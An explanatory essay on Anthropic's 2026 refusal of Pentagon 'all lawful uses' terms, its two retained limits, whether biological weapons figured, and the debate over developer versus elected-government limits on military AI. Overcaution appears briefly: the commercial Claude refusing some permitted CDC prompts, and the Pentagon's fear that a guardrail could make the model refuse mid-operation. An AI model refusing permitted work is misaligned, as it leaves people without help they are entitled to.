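# Anthropic's refusal of Pentagon contract terms, the bar on biological weapons, and what use restrictions do for a developer's safety credibility

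## What Anthropic refused, and where biological weapons come in

Anthropic is an American company that makes Claude, a family of large language models. These are computer systems that learn patterns from vast amounts of text and can then answer questions, write software, analyse documents and carry out other tasks. Seven former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021, and it has presented AI safety as its purpose ever since. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The relationship broke down in February 2026 over the terms of use. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) wanted the right to use Claude for anything the law allows. Anthropic refused, and within a week the government had told its agencies to stop using Claude and labelled the company a risk to national security.

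Anthropic refused to drop only two limits, which barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight. Biological weapons were not part of the dispute. Anthropic's general rules for customers forbid designing weapons, but no public record has turned up of the company declining a contract over bioweapons. By its own account, Anthropic was prepared to give up nearly all of its general rules for the Pentagon, including, on the plainest reading, the ban on designing weapons.

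### The usage policy, the addendum and Claude Gov

A usage policy is a developer's published list of what customers may and may not do with its models, and customers accept it as part of their contract. Paragraph 66 of Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the lawsuit the company filed against the government on 9 March, lists some uses that its policy forbids: selling illegal drugs, trafficking people, exploiting cyber vulnerabilities, watching people without their consent, and "designing weapons or delivery processes for the deployment of weapons". The last item covers pathogens as well as drones. The policy is only a promise by the customer. It is separate from the training that makes Claude decline dangerous requests and from the automatic safeguards that watch for harmful activity on the commercial version.

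Anthropic's contracts with military and intelligence customers include a government addendum that relaxes parts of the policy. In paragraph 71, Anthropic gives the example of analysing lawfully collected foreign intelligence, which the addendum permits and the civilian policy does not. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms in force in January 2026 for the companies that supply Claude to the Pentagon also allowed offensive cyber operations and certain kinds of intelligence collection. Those terms had always kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

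Neither Anthropic's account of the facts nor the court's settles whether the ban on designing weapons was also kept. Fortune (2026) described the two limits as the areas in which Anthropic restricted military use, which would mean that every other restriction had gone by February. That does not quite fit the court's account, in which Anthropic agreed, in talks that began in autumn 2025, to eliminate "most restrictions". Other restrictions must therefore still have been in place when the talks began.

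Claude Gov is a different kind of concession, a set of models rather than contract terms. Anthropic built these versions of Claude for national security customers, with feedback from the agencies, and the Pentagon has used them through partner companies since March 2025. Anthropic designed them to handle classified information, important foreign languages and cybersecurity data better. They also refuse less often than the public Claude, which may decline requests about classified documents, military operations or threat analysis that Claude Gov would help with. So the public model may decline a request that the addendum permits, and Claude Gov can in principle answer one that the customer's contract forbids.

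The Pentagon did not object to any of these limits at first. After 18 months of vetting, its counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while the restrictions were in force.

### From the July 2025 agreements to "any lawful use"

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract papers that the news site sued to obtain. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". They also agreed to brief officials on where the technology was heading and to join them in tabletop exercises, which simulate crises. In turn, the military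 could share test data and briefings on its operational problems.

When it announced the agreement, Anthropic said its "strict usage policies" were one reason Claude was suitable for sensitive national security work. It also said that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory was making Claude available to more than 10,000 staff, to support research that included nuclear deterrence. The ban on designing weapons, whatever it meant in practice, had not kept Claude out of a laboratory that works on the American nuclear arsenal.

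The later refusal concerned a different contract. *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, distinguishes the agreement Anthropic signed in 2025 from the new one it was negotiating when the talks failed, and from the one OpenAI signed. In a letter to the Secretary of Defense that March, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out that the Pentagon had accepted the two limits in July 2025. The Pentagon was now asking Anthropic to remove them.

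The new talks began in autumn 2025 over GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, had taken charge of the military's AI work in August. In an Associated Press story carried by SecurityWeek, he recalled reading Anthropic's contracts and finding the terms too restrictive. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its usage policy with an "all lawful uses" clause, which lets the customer use the model for anything the law permits, with no further limits from the developer. Before the end of the year, the Pentagon had extended the request from GenAI.mil to all its current and future uses of Claude, including those on classified networks, where The Intercept places the final break.

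At first, Michael put scenarios to Anthropic, such as a Chinese hypersonic missile or a drone swarm, and he said the company offered an exception for each one. After three months he gave up on this approach. He said "I can't predict for the next 20 years" what the military might want from AI.

Anthropic maintains that every draft it proposed would have allowed missile defence and similar uses, according to Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*. The two sides also dispute a meeting on 4 December. Michael later declared in the litigation that Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for permission to go past one of its limits. The District Court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond the usage policy itself, and traced Michael's complaint to the company's offer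 to permit exceptions. Each side has an interest in its own account, but the scenarios both describe involve missiles and drones, not pathogens.

On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, turned the demand into general policy. In a memorandum on AI strategy, under a heading that included the words "Out with Utopian Idealism", he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services within 180 days. Warren quotes a further requirement that models come without "usage policy constraints". Anthropic, which had been arguing with a negotiator about its own terms, was now asking for an exemption from a rule that applied to every developer.

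### The ultimatum and the refusal

By mid-February the Pentagon was threatening to end the relationship. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that the Pentagon wanted all four developers to accept "all lawful purposes" even in the most sensitive areas, including weapons development, intelligence collection and battlefield operations. This demand conflicted directly with Anthropic's general ban on designing weapons, so this was the time for the company to defend that ban if it ever intended to.

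Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. Sarah Heck, the company's head of policy, attended, and the government has not disputed her account of the meeting. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until about five o'clock on Friday 27 February to agree to "all lawful uses". If it did not, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel a company to supply what national security requires. Anthropic and Warren both later pointed out that the two threats contradict each other, since the first implies that the company is a danger to the military and the second that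 it is indispensable.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February in a statement published by Anthropic. His main objection to fully autonomous weapons was that the most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He wrote that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted. The objection to surveillance rested on what the law had failed to forbid. As Fortune summarised his argument, AI can combine public data that is innocuous in isolation, such as location records and browsing history, into a picture of any American's life. Anthropic later added in the complaint that such techniques were unimaginable when Congress wrote the surveillance laws.

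At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on Truth Social for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. In a post on X later that afternoon, Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and forbade every military contractor, supplier and partner to do any business with the company, military or otherwise.

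In law, a "supply-chain risk" is the risk that an adversary will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system, and the designation lets the Secretary of Defense exclude a supplier from contracts for such systems. Anthropic says it knows of no earlier case of the government applying the label to an American company. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received the letter the next evening. The company sued on 9 March, and in August a federal judge ruled the measures unlawful.

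### How close the two sides came

Michael and Amodei had been emailing since 4 December and exchanging draft contract wording. The emails became public on 30 June 2026 in one of Anthropic's lawsuits.

The extracts in The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) make the gap look wide. In January Michael wrote that he hoped for a "revised POV", and Amodei answered by restating his two limits. Michael called the guardrails "just not workable" and offered "one more chance to align on core principles". He also rejected an attempt to separate defensive from offensive weapons, since the military recognised no such distinction. Amodei complained that the Pentagon's draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines". He did not rely on the word "lawful" because, he noted, American law permits domestic surveillance.

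Elsewhere the two men sound more like they are stuck on the contract's wording. On 15 January Amodei detailed his proposed guardrails and explained that they came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail. He wrote that he was "not second-guessing" the military's expertise. A month later, in an email that appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026), he suggested that some of the company's intent had "gotten lost in the back and forth on legal language". He offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one.

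On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei updated contract wording with the comment "I think we are very close here", and added that he was running out of time. The timing is very odd, because two days earlier Michael had written the memorandum in which he called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". Hegseth had signed the designation on 3 March, though Anthropic would not receive the letter until the night of 4 March. On 5 March Michael announced on X that there was no active negotiation with the company. The same day, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* of "productive conversations" over the previous several days.

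Axios' *How Anthropic's Pentagon deal could get revived* (2026) reported that many people at Anthropic, or advising Amodei, believed the two sides had come very close to a deal. People on the losing end of a negotiation often believe that, but Michael's email is stronger evidence because it went against his own official position. But even if only a few words separated the two sides, those words could decide whether the limits had any force, which was Amodei's complaint. An engineering compromise had also failed already. According to The Decoder, Anthropic considered keeping its models on cloud servers, away from the weapons themselves, to rule out autonomous weapons, but judged this inadequate. OpenAI, which opened its own talks with Michael on 25 February, later used that arrangement as a selling point.

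Michael's explanation of the failure is simpler. He told Pirate Wires that the military already works under many restrictions and safety tests, and that Anthropic "just couldn't get there" on accepting all lawful use. His account deserves some caution because, as The Next Web notes, his financial disclosures show that he held stock in Anthropic's rival xAI. Anthropic's account comes largely from a lawsuit. In *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*, the blogger CDR Salamander (2026) complained in August, fairly, that first-hand reports were few and that the second-hand ones conflicted in places. But Michael and Amodei describe the same two limits as the subject of the dispute.

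### Whether biology ever came up

Amodei wrote on 5 March that "our only concerns" had been the exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. If the Pentagon had also refused to rule out biological weapons, he would have had every reason to say so, since Anthropic was under attack for "arrogance" and the disclosure would have gained it a good deal of sympathy. He made no such claim, and none of the emails that The Next Web quotes concerns biology.

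The closest thing to a biological dispute in the court's findings involves a civilian agency. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and the model refused some of its prompts. The government's lawyers raised this repeatedly in their briefs. It also appears in the emails, where Anthropic reported that the issue was "now almost resolved". The District Court does not describe the prompts. Given the CDC's work, it is reasonable to guess that they concerned dangerous pathogens, but the court's account does not confirm this. According to the court, once Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission. Anthropic treated the refusals as a fault to fix rather than a limit to defend, and no contract depended on them.

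However, TensorFeed claims that Anthropic "has refused specific contracts on these grounds before", after describing the company's policy as prohibiting the use of Claude for weapons of mass destruction, cyberweapons and attacks on critical infrastructure. TensorFeed names no customer, gives no date and cites no source. Even if the claim is true, it covers all three prohibitions, so the contracts could all have been about hacking. Somebody could follow up the claim, but there is too little evidence to count it as a documented refusal.

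### What Anthropic had agreed to give up

Paragraphs 75 to 79 of Anthropic's complaint are the most relevant to biological weapons, although they don't mention them. Anthropic says that in autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked it to "excise its Usage Policy" and let the military use Claude for "all lawful uses" (paragraph 75). It says it "substantially agreed to the proposal", except for lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight (paragraph 76) and mass surveillance of Americans (paragraph 77). Anthropic ties both exceptions to its founding purpose (paragraph 78) and denies that the policy ever gave it any control over military operations (paragraph 79).

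In paragraph 66, the ban on designing weapons is one of the usage policy's rules. If the policy goes and only two limits survive, that ban goes too, along with any ban on biological weapons that the Pentagon had accepted by accepting the policy. The contract would have included Anthropic's objections to autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but nothing about biological weapons.

This is an inference, since Anthropic does not state in these paragraphs that it offered the Pentagon a contract without a bioweapons clause, and there are decent reasons to doubt that it did. The word "substantially" leaves room for other limits that stayed because nobody objected to them. The District Court similarly found only that Anthropic agreed to eliminate "most restrictions". A promise not to make biological weapons would likely have stayed, since the Pentagon would lose little by promising not to do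 something already illegal. The complaint is also advocacy. Anthropic wanted the judge to see it as an accommodating supplier, so it had a motive to make its concessions sound large.

But the court listed those concessions among the undisputed facts, and Amodei's statement of 5 March leaves as little room for a third limit as the complaint does. The inference is strongest for the general ban on designing weapons, because the Pentagon plainly wanted freedom of action there. Axios had reported that weapons development was part of the Pentagon's demand. The inference is weaker for biological weapons, because the Pentagon would have lost almost nothing by leaving a clause against them in place.

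Even if the inference is right, it does not follow that Anthropic was willing to help anyone make a biological weapon. The clause it was ready to sign covers only lawful uses, and biological weapons are unlawful. This may be why the company could give up the weapons rule but keep the other two. The law permits some mass surveillance, as Amodei told Michael, so a limit to lawful uses would not rule that out. Similarly, the Pentagon might be legally free to use Claude in autonomous weapons before Claude was fit for the job. This explanation extends Amodei's reasoning about surveillance to a subject he was not discussing, but it makes better sense of the company's choices than the idea that it cared more about surveillance than about biological weapons.

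By accepting an "all lawful uses" clause, Anthropic would have given up its own definition of prohibited use. A customer who designs a weapon breaches Anthropic's usage policy, whatever government lawyers think of the project. Under the clause, Anthropic could object only if the work was illegal. Both rules prohibit an openly offensive bioweapons programme, but they can differ on biodefence, meaning research to protect against biological attack, because studying how a pathogen might be made more dangerous can involve the same laboratory work whether the purpose is a vaccine or a weapon. If the government classed such a project as defensive and the law permitted it, Claude could work on it and Anthropic would have no contractual grounds to object.

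## The view that developers should limit what a military customer may do

Anthropic was willing to let the law decide most questions about military use but insisted on two limits of its own. Supporters of this position argue that a developer knows better than its customers how its models fail, that the law lags behind what the models make possible, that some harms are too large or too permanent for courts and elections to correct afterwards, and that a company may decline a sale it objects to. People often treat these four claims as one argument, but they support different limits, and some will remain valid longer than others.

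### What the developer knows

Amodei objects to fully autonomous weapons because today's models are too unreliable, an objection a manufacturer might make to any misuse of its product. In his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic would "not knowingly provide a product that puts America's warfighters and civilians at risk". He added that such weapons cannot match the judgement of trained troops and need guardrails "which don't exist today". The reason to take Anthropic's word for this is that it knows its own models, a point Amodei had made to Michael in January.

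Anthropic can make this argument only until models are reliable and the guardrails exist, as Amodei acknowledged. He called partially autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, "vital to the defense of democracy" and accepted that fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense".

A developer's superior knowledge of its model is a better reason to warn the Pentagon about a use than to veto it. Anthropic could hand over its test results and let the Pentagon decide. To justify refusing, supporters must also argue that the Pentagon might ignore the warning, or that a company shares the blame for deaths it could foresee. Amodei's words "knowingly provide" suggest that he had shared blame in mind.

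More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google, including Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean, filed a brief supporting Anthropic on the day it sued, as Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Google employees back Anthropic over basic human rights safeguards*. In June, employees of the two companies told the court that lethal autonomous weapons pose several risks when no human oversees them, according to Briseño (2026) in *OpenAI, Google Workers Back Anthropic In DOD Usage Feud*. These employees build models similar to Anthropic's, and their employers stood to gain from its exclusion, so their agreement is decent evidence for the technical claim about these risks.

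Other supporters oppose autonomous weapons for reasons that, unlike Amodei's, better engineering would not remove. In a brief, fourteen scholars filing as Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026) argue that in a just war a human being must judge whether an attack is proportionate and whether it spares civilians, which takes practical wisdom, "not mere pattern matching". They would therefore reject the weapons "even if shown to be perfectly reliable". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues more mildly that although humans make mistakes too, it is reasonable to expect an accountable person to be involved in a decision to kill. These objections do not depend on anything that only a developer knows, so they are equally good arguments for a law or a treaty. The Vatican has called for a global moratorium.

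### Where the law falls short

A more accurate model makes mass surveillance more dangerous, so a model's reliability is a poor basis for deciding whether to allow its use for that purpose. Amodei called the practice "incompatible with democratic values" and cited gaps in the law to support his argument.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Center for Democracy and Technology made this argument most fully in a brief attached to the ACLU's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). Commercial brokers collect and sell location and browsing records from phone apps and websites. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, has acknowledged buying location data from American phones, and its analysts need only internal approval to search it. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 requires agencies to get a warrant, court order or subpoena for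 some data held by communications companies, but it does not cover brokers. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that the government needed a warrant to obtain seven days of phone-location history. The Defense Intelligence Agency considers that ruling narrow and says it does not address purchases.

The government can already buy the data lawfully. Until recently, people had some protection because making sense of it could take dozens of analysts weeks or months. AI can do this work in moments, and can even match unnamed phones to their owners.

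The ACLU also doubts that the word "lawful" offers much protection even where a law exists, because government lawyers often interpret surveillance law in secret. For nearly a decade, the National Security Agency collected records of virtually every phone call in the United States under a statute that covered only records "relevant" to an investigation. In *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander writes that Anthropic could in theory wait for an illegal request and challenge it in court, but he expects that the work would be so heavily classified that the company could not even mention it.

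Civil liberties groups might set different limits than Anthropic did. The ACLU cites reports that the company did not object to Claude being used on data collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which can include Americans' messages to people abroad.

The law also leaves a gap on autonomous weapons, which the Pentagon regulates mainly through its own Directive 3000.09. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Congress requires the Pentagon to report any change to the directive within 30 days and to report each year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. The Pentagon could still rewrite the directive under these requirements. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it did not want AI weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Security Management's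 *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails*. A later secretary could change that policy.

Congress could close both gaps by setting rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026) that if it had done so, Anthropic would probably have been far more comfortable selling to the military, and that Hegseth's threat to compel the company "would have never arisen". His argument is persuasive if the rules would have been strict. But a statute that allowed fully autonomous weapons would not have made Claude any more reliable, and Amodei would presumably have objected to mass surveillance even if Congress had approved it.

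Some senators have tried to write the limits into law. Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would restrict the Pentagon's use of AI to detonate nuclear weapons or track people in the United States, according to techyes' *Senator schiff anthropic autonomous weapons mass surveillance* (2026). Adam Schiff was drafting a bill on similar issues. People who defend developers' limits because the law has gaps see those limits as a stopgap until such bills pass.

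### Harm that nobody can undo

Courts, elections and inquiries mostly correct mistakes after they happen. That is too late when the harm is enormous or permanent, so the safeguards have to come first. This reasoning applies to some extent to autonomous weapons, since deaths caused by a faulty drone can't be reversed. It applies much better to biological weapons, because an engineered disease could spread far beyond the control of whoever released it.

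Few of Anthropic's supporters mentioned biological weapons, but Alan Raul, a lawyer who heads the board of the Society for the Rule of Law, did. In *Trump's Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond with a Law*, Raul (2026) wrote that sound governance means planning for catastrophic risks, such as AI "being maliciously abused to build bioweapons". He listed this risk beside Anthropic's worry that AI was not yet ready to control autonomous weapons.

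As models improve, one of the two dangers shrinks, but the danger from biological weapons grows, because a model that is bad at biology is not much use to a weapon-maker. A limit on biological weapons therefore becomes more important with progress. This reason for a limit would also remain if Congress modernised the law. A treaty and a federal statute already ban biological weapons, but the bans don't make the disease any less deadly.

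But Raul was arguing for a national policy, not a clause in a private contract. He was also worried about malicious users, whereas the Pentagon's biological research is officially defensive. His argument applies to a Pentagon contract only if one fears an accident in defensive research or a future government with worse intentions.

In *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?* (2026), Robert Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, suggests that a far-sighted defence secretary might welcome contractual limits. Such a secretary would trust himself, but would want to restrain "a less scrupulous secretary of defence down the road". Wiblin's point is general, but it applies especially well to a bioweapons clause, which would barely restrict an honest secretary. Anthropic could have used this argument to seek such a clause as a third limit.

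### The right to decline a sale

None of these arguments is necessary if a company may simply refuse to sell. *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* (Rozenshtein, 2026) starts from the principle that companies choose their customers and their terms, that a customer who dislikes the terms can buy elsewhere, and that "neither side gets to conscript the other." Amodei accepted that the Pentagon has the same freedom when he wrote that choosing contractors was the department's "prerogative".

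A developer's legal right to set such limits is less secure than the principle behind it. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can give military orders priority, which is routine. He can also require companies to accept contracts, and he can allocate goods and services on conditions he considers necessary, though presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. Rozenshtein explains that a court would have to decide whether Claude without the usage policy is the same product on different terms or a product that Anthropic offers to nobody. If it is the same product, the act's broad wording arguably favours the government. If it is a different one, the act does not clearly authorise the demand. An order to retrain Claude without its built-in safeguards would look much more like a demand for a new product. Senator Warren objected that Congress had not passed the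 act to help officials "extort American companies", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026).

Someone can defend Anthropic's right to turn down the contract even if they think its limits, such as the one on autonomous weapons, were unwise. This helps explain why such a varied group supported it in court.

Many of Anthropic's supporters were mainly defending it against punishment, so their support does not show that they all agreed with its limits. Nearly 150 former judges argued only that courts should not defer to the government whenever it invokes national security, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Ex-Judges Say Anthropic Case Doesn't Merit Court Deference*. Members of the Society for the Rule of Law (2026) called the designation "purely pretextual". In *Tech giants and ex military leaders support Anthropic's legal challenge* (2026),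 Desmarais quotes a brief backed by the former CIA director Michael Hayden that accuses Hegseth of "retribution against a private company". A separate brief from groups including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Cato relied on freedom of speech.

Microsoft (2026) endorsed limits, but more cautiously than the headlines suggested. It told the court that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance or let "autonomous machines" independently "start a war". Anthropic's limit goes well beyond starting a war, since it also covers a drone that picks its own targets in a war already under way. Microsoft also had a commercial interest, because it sells products containing Claude to the Pentagon. Most of its brief concerns the cost of suddenly removing Claude.

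A letter to Congress, published as the Foundation for American Innovation's *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon's Attack on Anthropic* (2026), defended both limits on their merits. The signatories, who included two former Navy secretaries and several retired admirals, wrote that the limits "are not fringe positions". However, they disagreed with Anthropic about who should set the limits, writing that Congress should define and enforce them rather than leave this to a contract dispute.

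Warren was more open to limits in the contract itself. She argued that the Pentagon has a "strategic, legal, and moral responsibility" to use AI with meaningful constraints. She thought Hegseth's cuts to the offices Congress created to prevent civilian deaths had made those constraints more important. The public seems to lean the same way. Wiblin cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support AI companies restricting military use as to say the military should use the tools however it wants.

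### Hypocrisy and naivety

Many of Anthropic's defenders had spent years asking for more government control of AI. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen mocked them for opposing it as soon as it arrived. Wiblin, who had called for such oversight himself, replies that nobody wanted every kind of government control. Someone can want a fire chief to be able to close streets for public safety and still object when the chief closes them to collect bribes. Similarly, someone can support safety standards for AI developers and oppose forcing a company to assist mass surveillance. This answers the charge of hypocrisy, but it does not settle whether the government or the developer should decide when they disagree.

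Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argues that this view is naive. Amodei has compared advances in AI to nuclear weapons. If the comparison is right, Thompson says, a company that builds such AI is creating a rival centre of power, which no government will tolerate. He concludes that Anthropic had to submit or expect the government to try to destroy it.

Wiblin replies that Thompson may have predicted how powerful governments behave, but that does not make the behaviour acceptable. He adds that a government that really feared private superweapons would have sought rules for the whole industry, whereas this one punished a single company over contract terms. He also thought in March that Anthropic had a good chance in court, and the August ruling that the measures were unlawful supported his view. Refusing was risky but not pointless, even though the government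 had more power.

Critics also argue that a private company should not overrule elected leaders. That objection is harder to dismiss, because it would apply even if the Pentagon had done nothing wrong.

### When a developer's limits are bad ones

Rozenshtein, who distrusts the Trump administration, calls siding with Anthropic against it "the easy case". For the hard case, he imagines a different president in 2029 and a developer such as xAI that refuses to let its models support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement.

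This developer could make most of Anthropic's arguments equally well. It has the same right to decline a sale. It could say that its model makes too many mistakes to handle asylum claims, and that might be true. It could also complain that asylum law is out of date. But it could not argue that the use risks catastrophic harm. Supporters of private limits therefore cannot rely on a developer's freedom and expertise alone, unless they are willing to accept whatever limits a developer chooses.

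Rozenshtein answers that the future president should be able to drop xAI and find another supplier. This works if another supplier is ready. In February, Claude was so embedded in the Pentagon's classified systems that replacing it would probably have taken at least three months, according to an estimate from Defense One quoted in Security Management. During such a period, the supplier's private rules can restrict the government almost as a law would. Supporters of private limits should therefore want the customer to know the limits in advance and be able to leave without much disruption. Anthropic did fairly well by this standard, because its limits were in the contract from the start and it offered to help with the move to another supplier.

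They also need a test for the limits, which could be whether a limit stops the government from harming people or from protecting them. Anthropic's two limits restrict what the state may do to people, while the imaginary xAI would be withholding help that the law already promises. But a developer that believed asylum harmed American citizens could describe its refusal as preventing harm, so the test needs some standard other than the developer's opinion. For unreliable weapons, that standard could be test results that outsiders can check. A standard for surveillance is harder to find. Rozenshtein points out that intelligence agencies might need AI analysis of public information to find genuine threats, and that reasonable people disagree about how much of it to allow.

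A ban on biological weapons is the easiest restriction to accept, because United States law already prohibits them. People could accept it without trusting the politics of Anthropic or xAI.

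## The view that law and elected government should set the limits

Voters who dislike how the military fights can replace the president who commands it and the members of Congress who fund it, but they cannot vote out the chief executive of Anthropic. The Pentagon and its defenders therefore conclude that elected government should decide what the military does with AI, even if the company's limits are wise.

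### Who answers for the use of force

Michael made the argument most carefully in February, in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to 'cross the Rubicon'*. He said that Congress writes bills, the president signs them, agencies turn them into regulations, and the Pentagon complies. He refused to let a company "dictate a new set of policies above and beyond what Congress has passed", and called that undemocratic. He did not object to guardrails, but wanted them "tuned for military applications". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a similar argument to his own staff in March. He told them they might approve of one military strike and not another, but "you don't get to weigh in on that", according to a CNBC report quoted by Techdirt.

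Amodei accepted the principle too. The District Court quotes a passage from his February statement in which he wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. The disagreement is over whether a standing limit in a contract counts as a military decision.

Contracts routinely add duties that no statute requires, so Michael needs more than the complaint that Anthropic's terms went beyond the law. His better argument is that the use of force is special. If soldiers die because their software was restricted, the public will blame the president, who therefore needs authority to match that responsibility. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, gives the seller's side in The Daily Wire's *Are Biden-Era AI Ties Behind Pentagon Showdown In Trump's War Department?* He says that if a developer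 sells the government something dangerous and it goes badly wrong, both the public and the government will blame the developer. That risk is a good reason for a developer to be careful about selling, but a weaker reason for it to have a say in how the buyer fights.

Scott Alexander notes on Astral Codex Ten that the government had already agreed to the limits, which complicates this argument. In a March 2026 interview with Pirate Wires, Michael said the Biden officials who signed the first deals had been "asleep at the wheel", but Hegseth's Pentagon had accepted the same terms. Still, an elected government can change its mind about what it wants to buy.

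The argument is strongest where Congress has made a rule. Where it hasn't, Michael told The Daily Wire, the Pentagon would follow its own policies, because "it's our province to decide how we fight and win wars". For autonomous weapons, that policy is mostly a directive that the defence secretary can rewrite. So the choice was often between an appointed official and a company executive. The official answers to an elected president, which gives him a stronger claim than Amodei to set the limits, but a weaker one than Congress.

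### Twenty-five pages of restrictions

Michael told Pirate Wires that when he read Anthropic's contract in August 2025, he found "25 pages of terms and conditions of things I can't do", including planning kinetic strikes (attacks with physical force, such as bombs and missiles). He thought the contract was better suited to an insurance company. On the Ruthless podcast, which CDR Salamander transcribed in August 2026, he said the terms also ruled out battlefield management and defence against a missile attack.

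This is hard to reconcile with Michael's memorandum of 2 March, in which he complained that Anthropic had questioned a military use "clearly permitted under the Terms of Service" of its contract with a prime contractor. He was apparently referring to the January raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, which involved kinetic strikes. He may have been referring to two different contracts. Either way, the 25 pages are a better explanation for why Michael wanted a new contract than for why the talks failed, since Anthropic had by then agreed to drop most of its restrictions.

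Michael used two examples in the negotiations. In one, hundreds of drones descend at night on a base full of sleeping troops, too many for people to fight off, and an AI system aims a laser at the drones. Michael says Anthropic granted an exception for this. In the other, a hypersonic missile is 90 seconds away. By his account in Pirate Wires, Anthropic answered that this might be an exception too, "but just call me every time something happens". Anthropic told Semafor that his account of that answer was "patently false".

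Michael told Pirate Wires that 20 people in the room could confirm his version. In a social media post quoted in *Anthropic vs DoW 6*, he counted 15 witnesses and recalled Amodei saying only that he would "consider an exception" for a missile attack. The change in wording matters far more than the change in the count, because offering to consider an exception is ordinary bargaining. Michael's alarm is justified only if Amodei made the absurd request that the military telephone its supplier while a missile was in the air.

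By Michael's account, Anthropic was willing to allow the drone defence and was amenable to automation in Golden Dome, a planned missile shield based partly in space. So his examples do not describe anything the company insisted on forbidding. He would reply that he had to think of each one first. He told Pirate Wires that he couldn't know every exception for "a three-million-person department", and an officer who needs one that nobody foresaw may have no time to ask.

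A senior administration official told Axios that there was also a considerable grey area around what the two limits covered. The drone example supports this. Michael describes a laser that destroys unmanned drones as needing an exception, yet one could argue that a limit on lethal autonomous warfare never applied to it, because it need not kill anybody. The word "lawful" also has grey areas, but the Pentagon's lawyers can settle those without consulting a supplier.

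CDR Salamander worked in Kabul planning operations for the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, where allied governments attached "national caveats" to their troops. He gives the example of a district where only 100 of 2,500 soldiers could go on combat missions. His experience is decent evidence that restrictions set by others make planning very difficult. But the coalition accepted those troops anyway, presumably because restricted help was better than none. The Pentagon could have made the same judgement about Claude, although it would have been accepting limits from a company rather than an allied government.

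### A refusal in the middle of a fight

After the Maduro raid, an Anthropic executive asked Palantir, the defence software company through which the military was using Claude, what part the model had played. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) describes an interview in which Michael said that hearing about this made him worry about the next raid. He asked Hegseth what would happen if the software went down, or a guardrail made it refuse, "and we left our people at risk". Claude had been the only AI model authorised for classified work until shortly before the interview, so the Pentagon had no substitute at the time.

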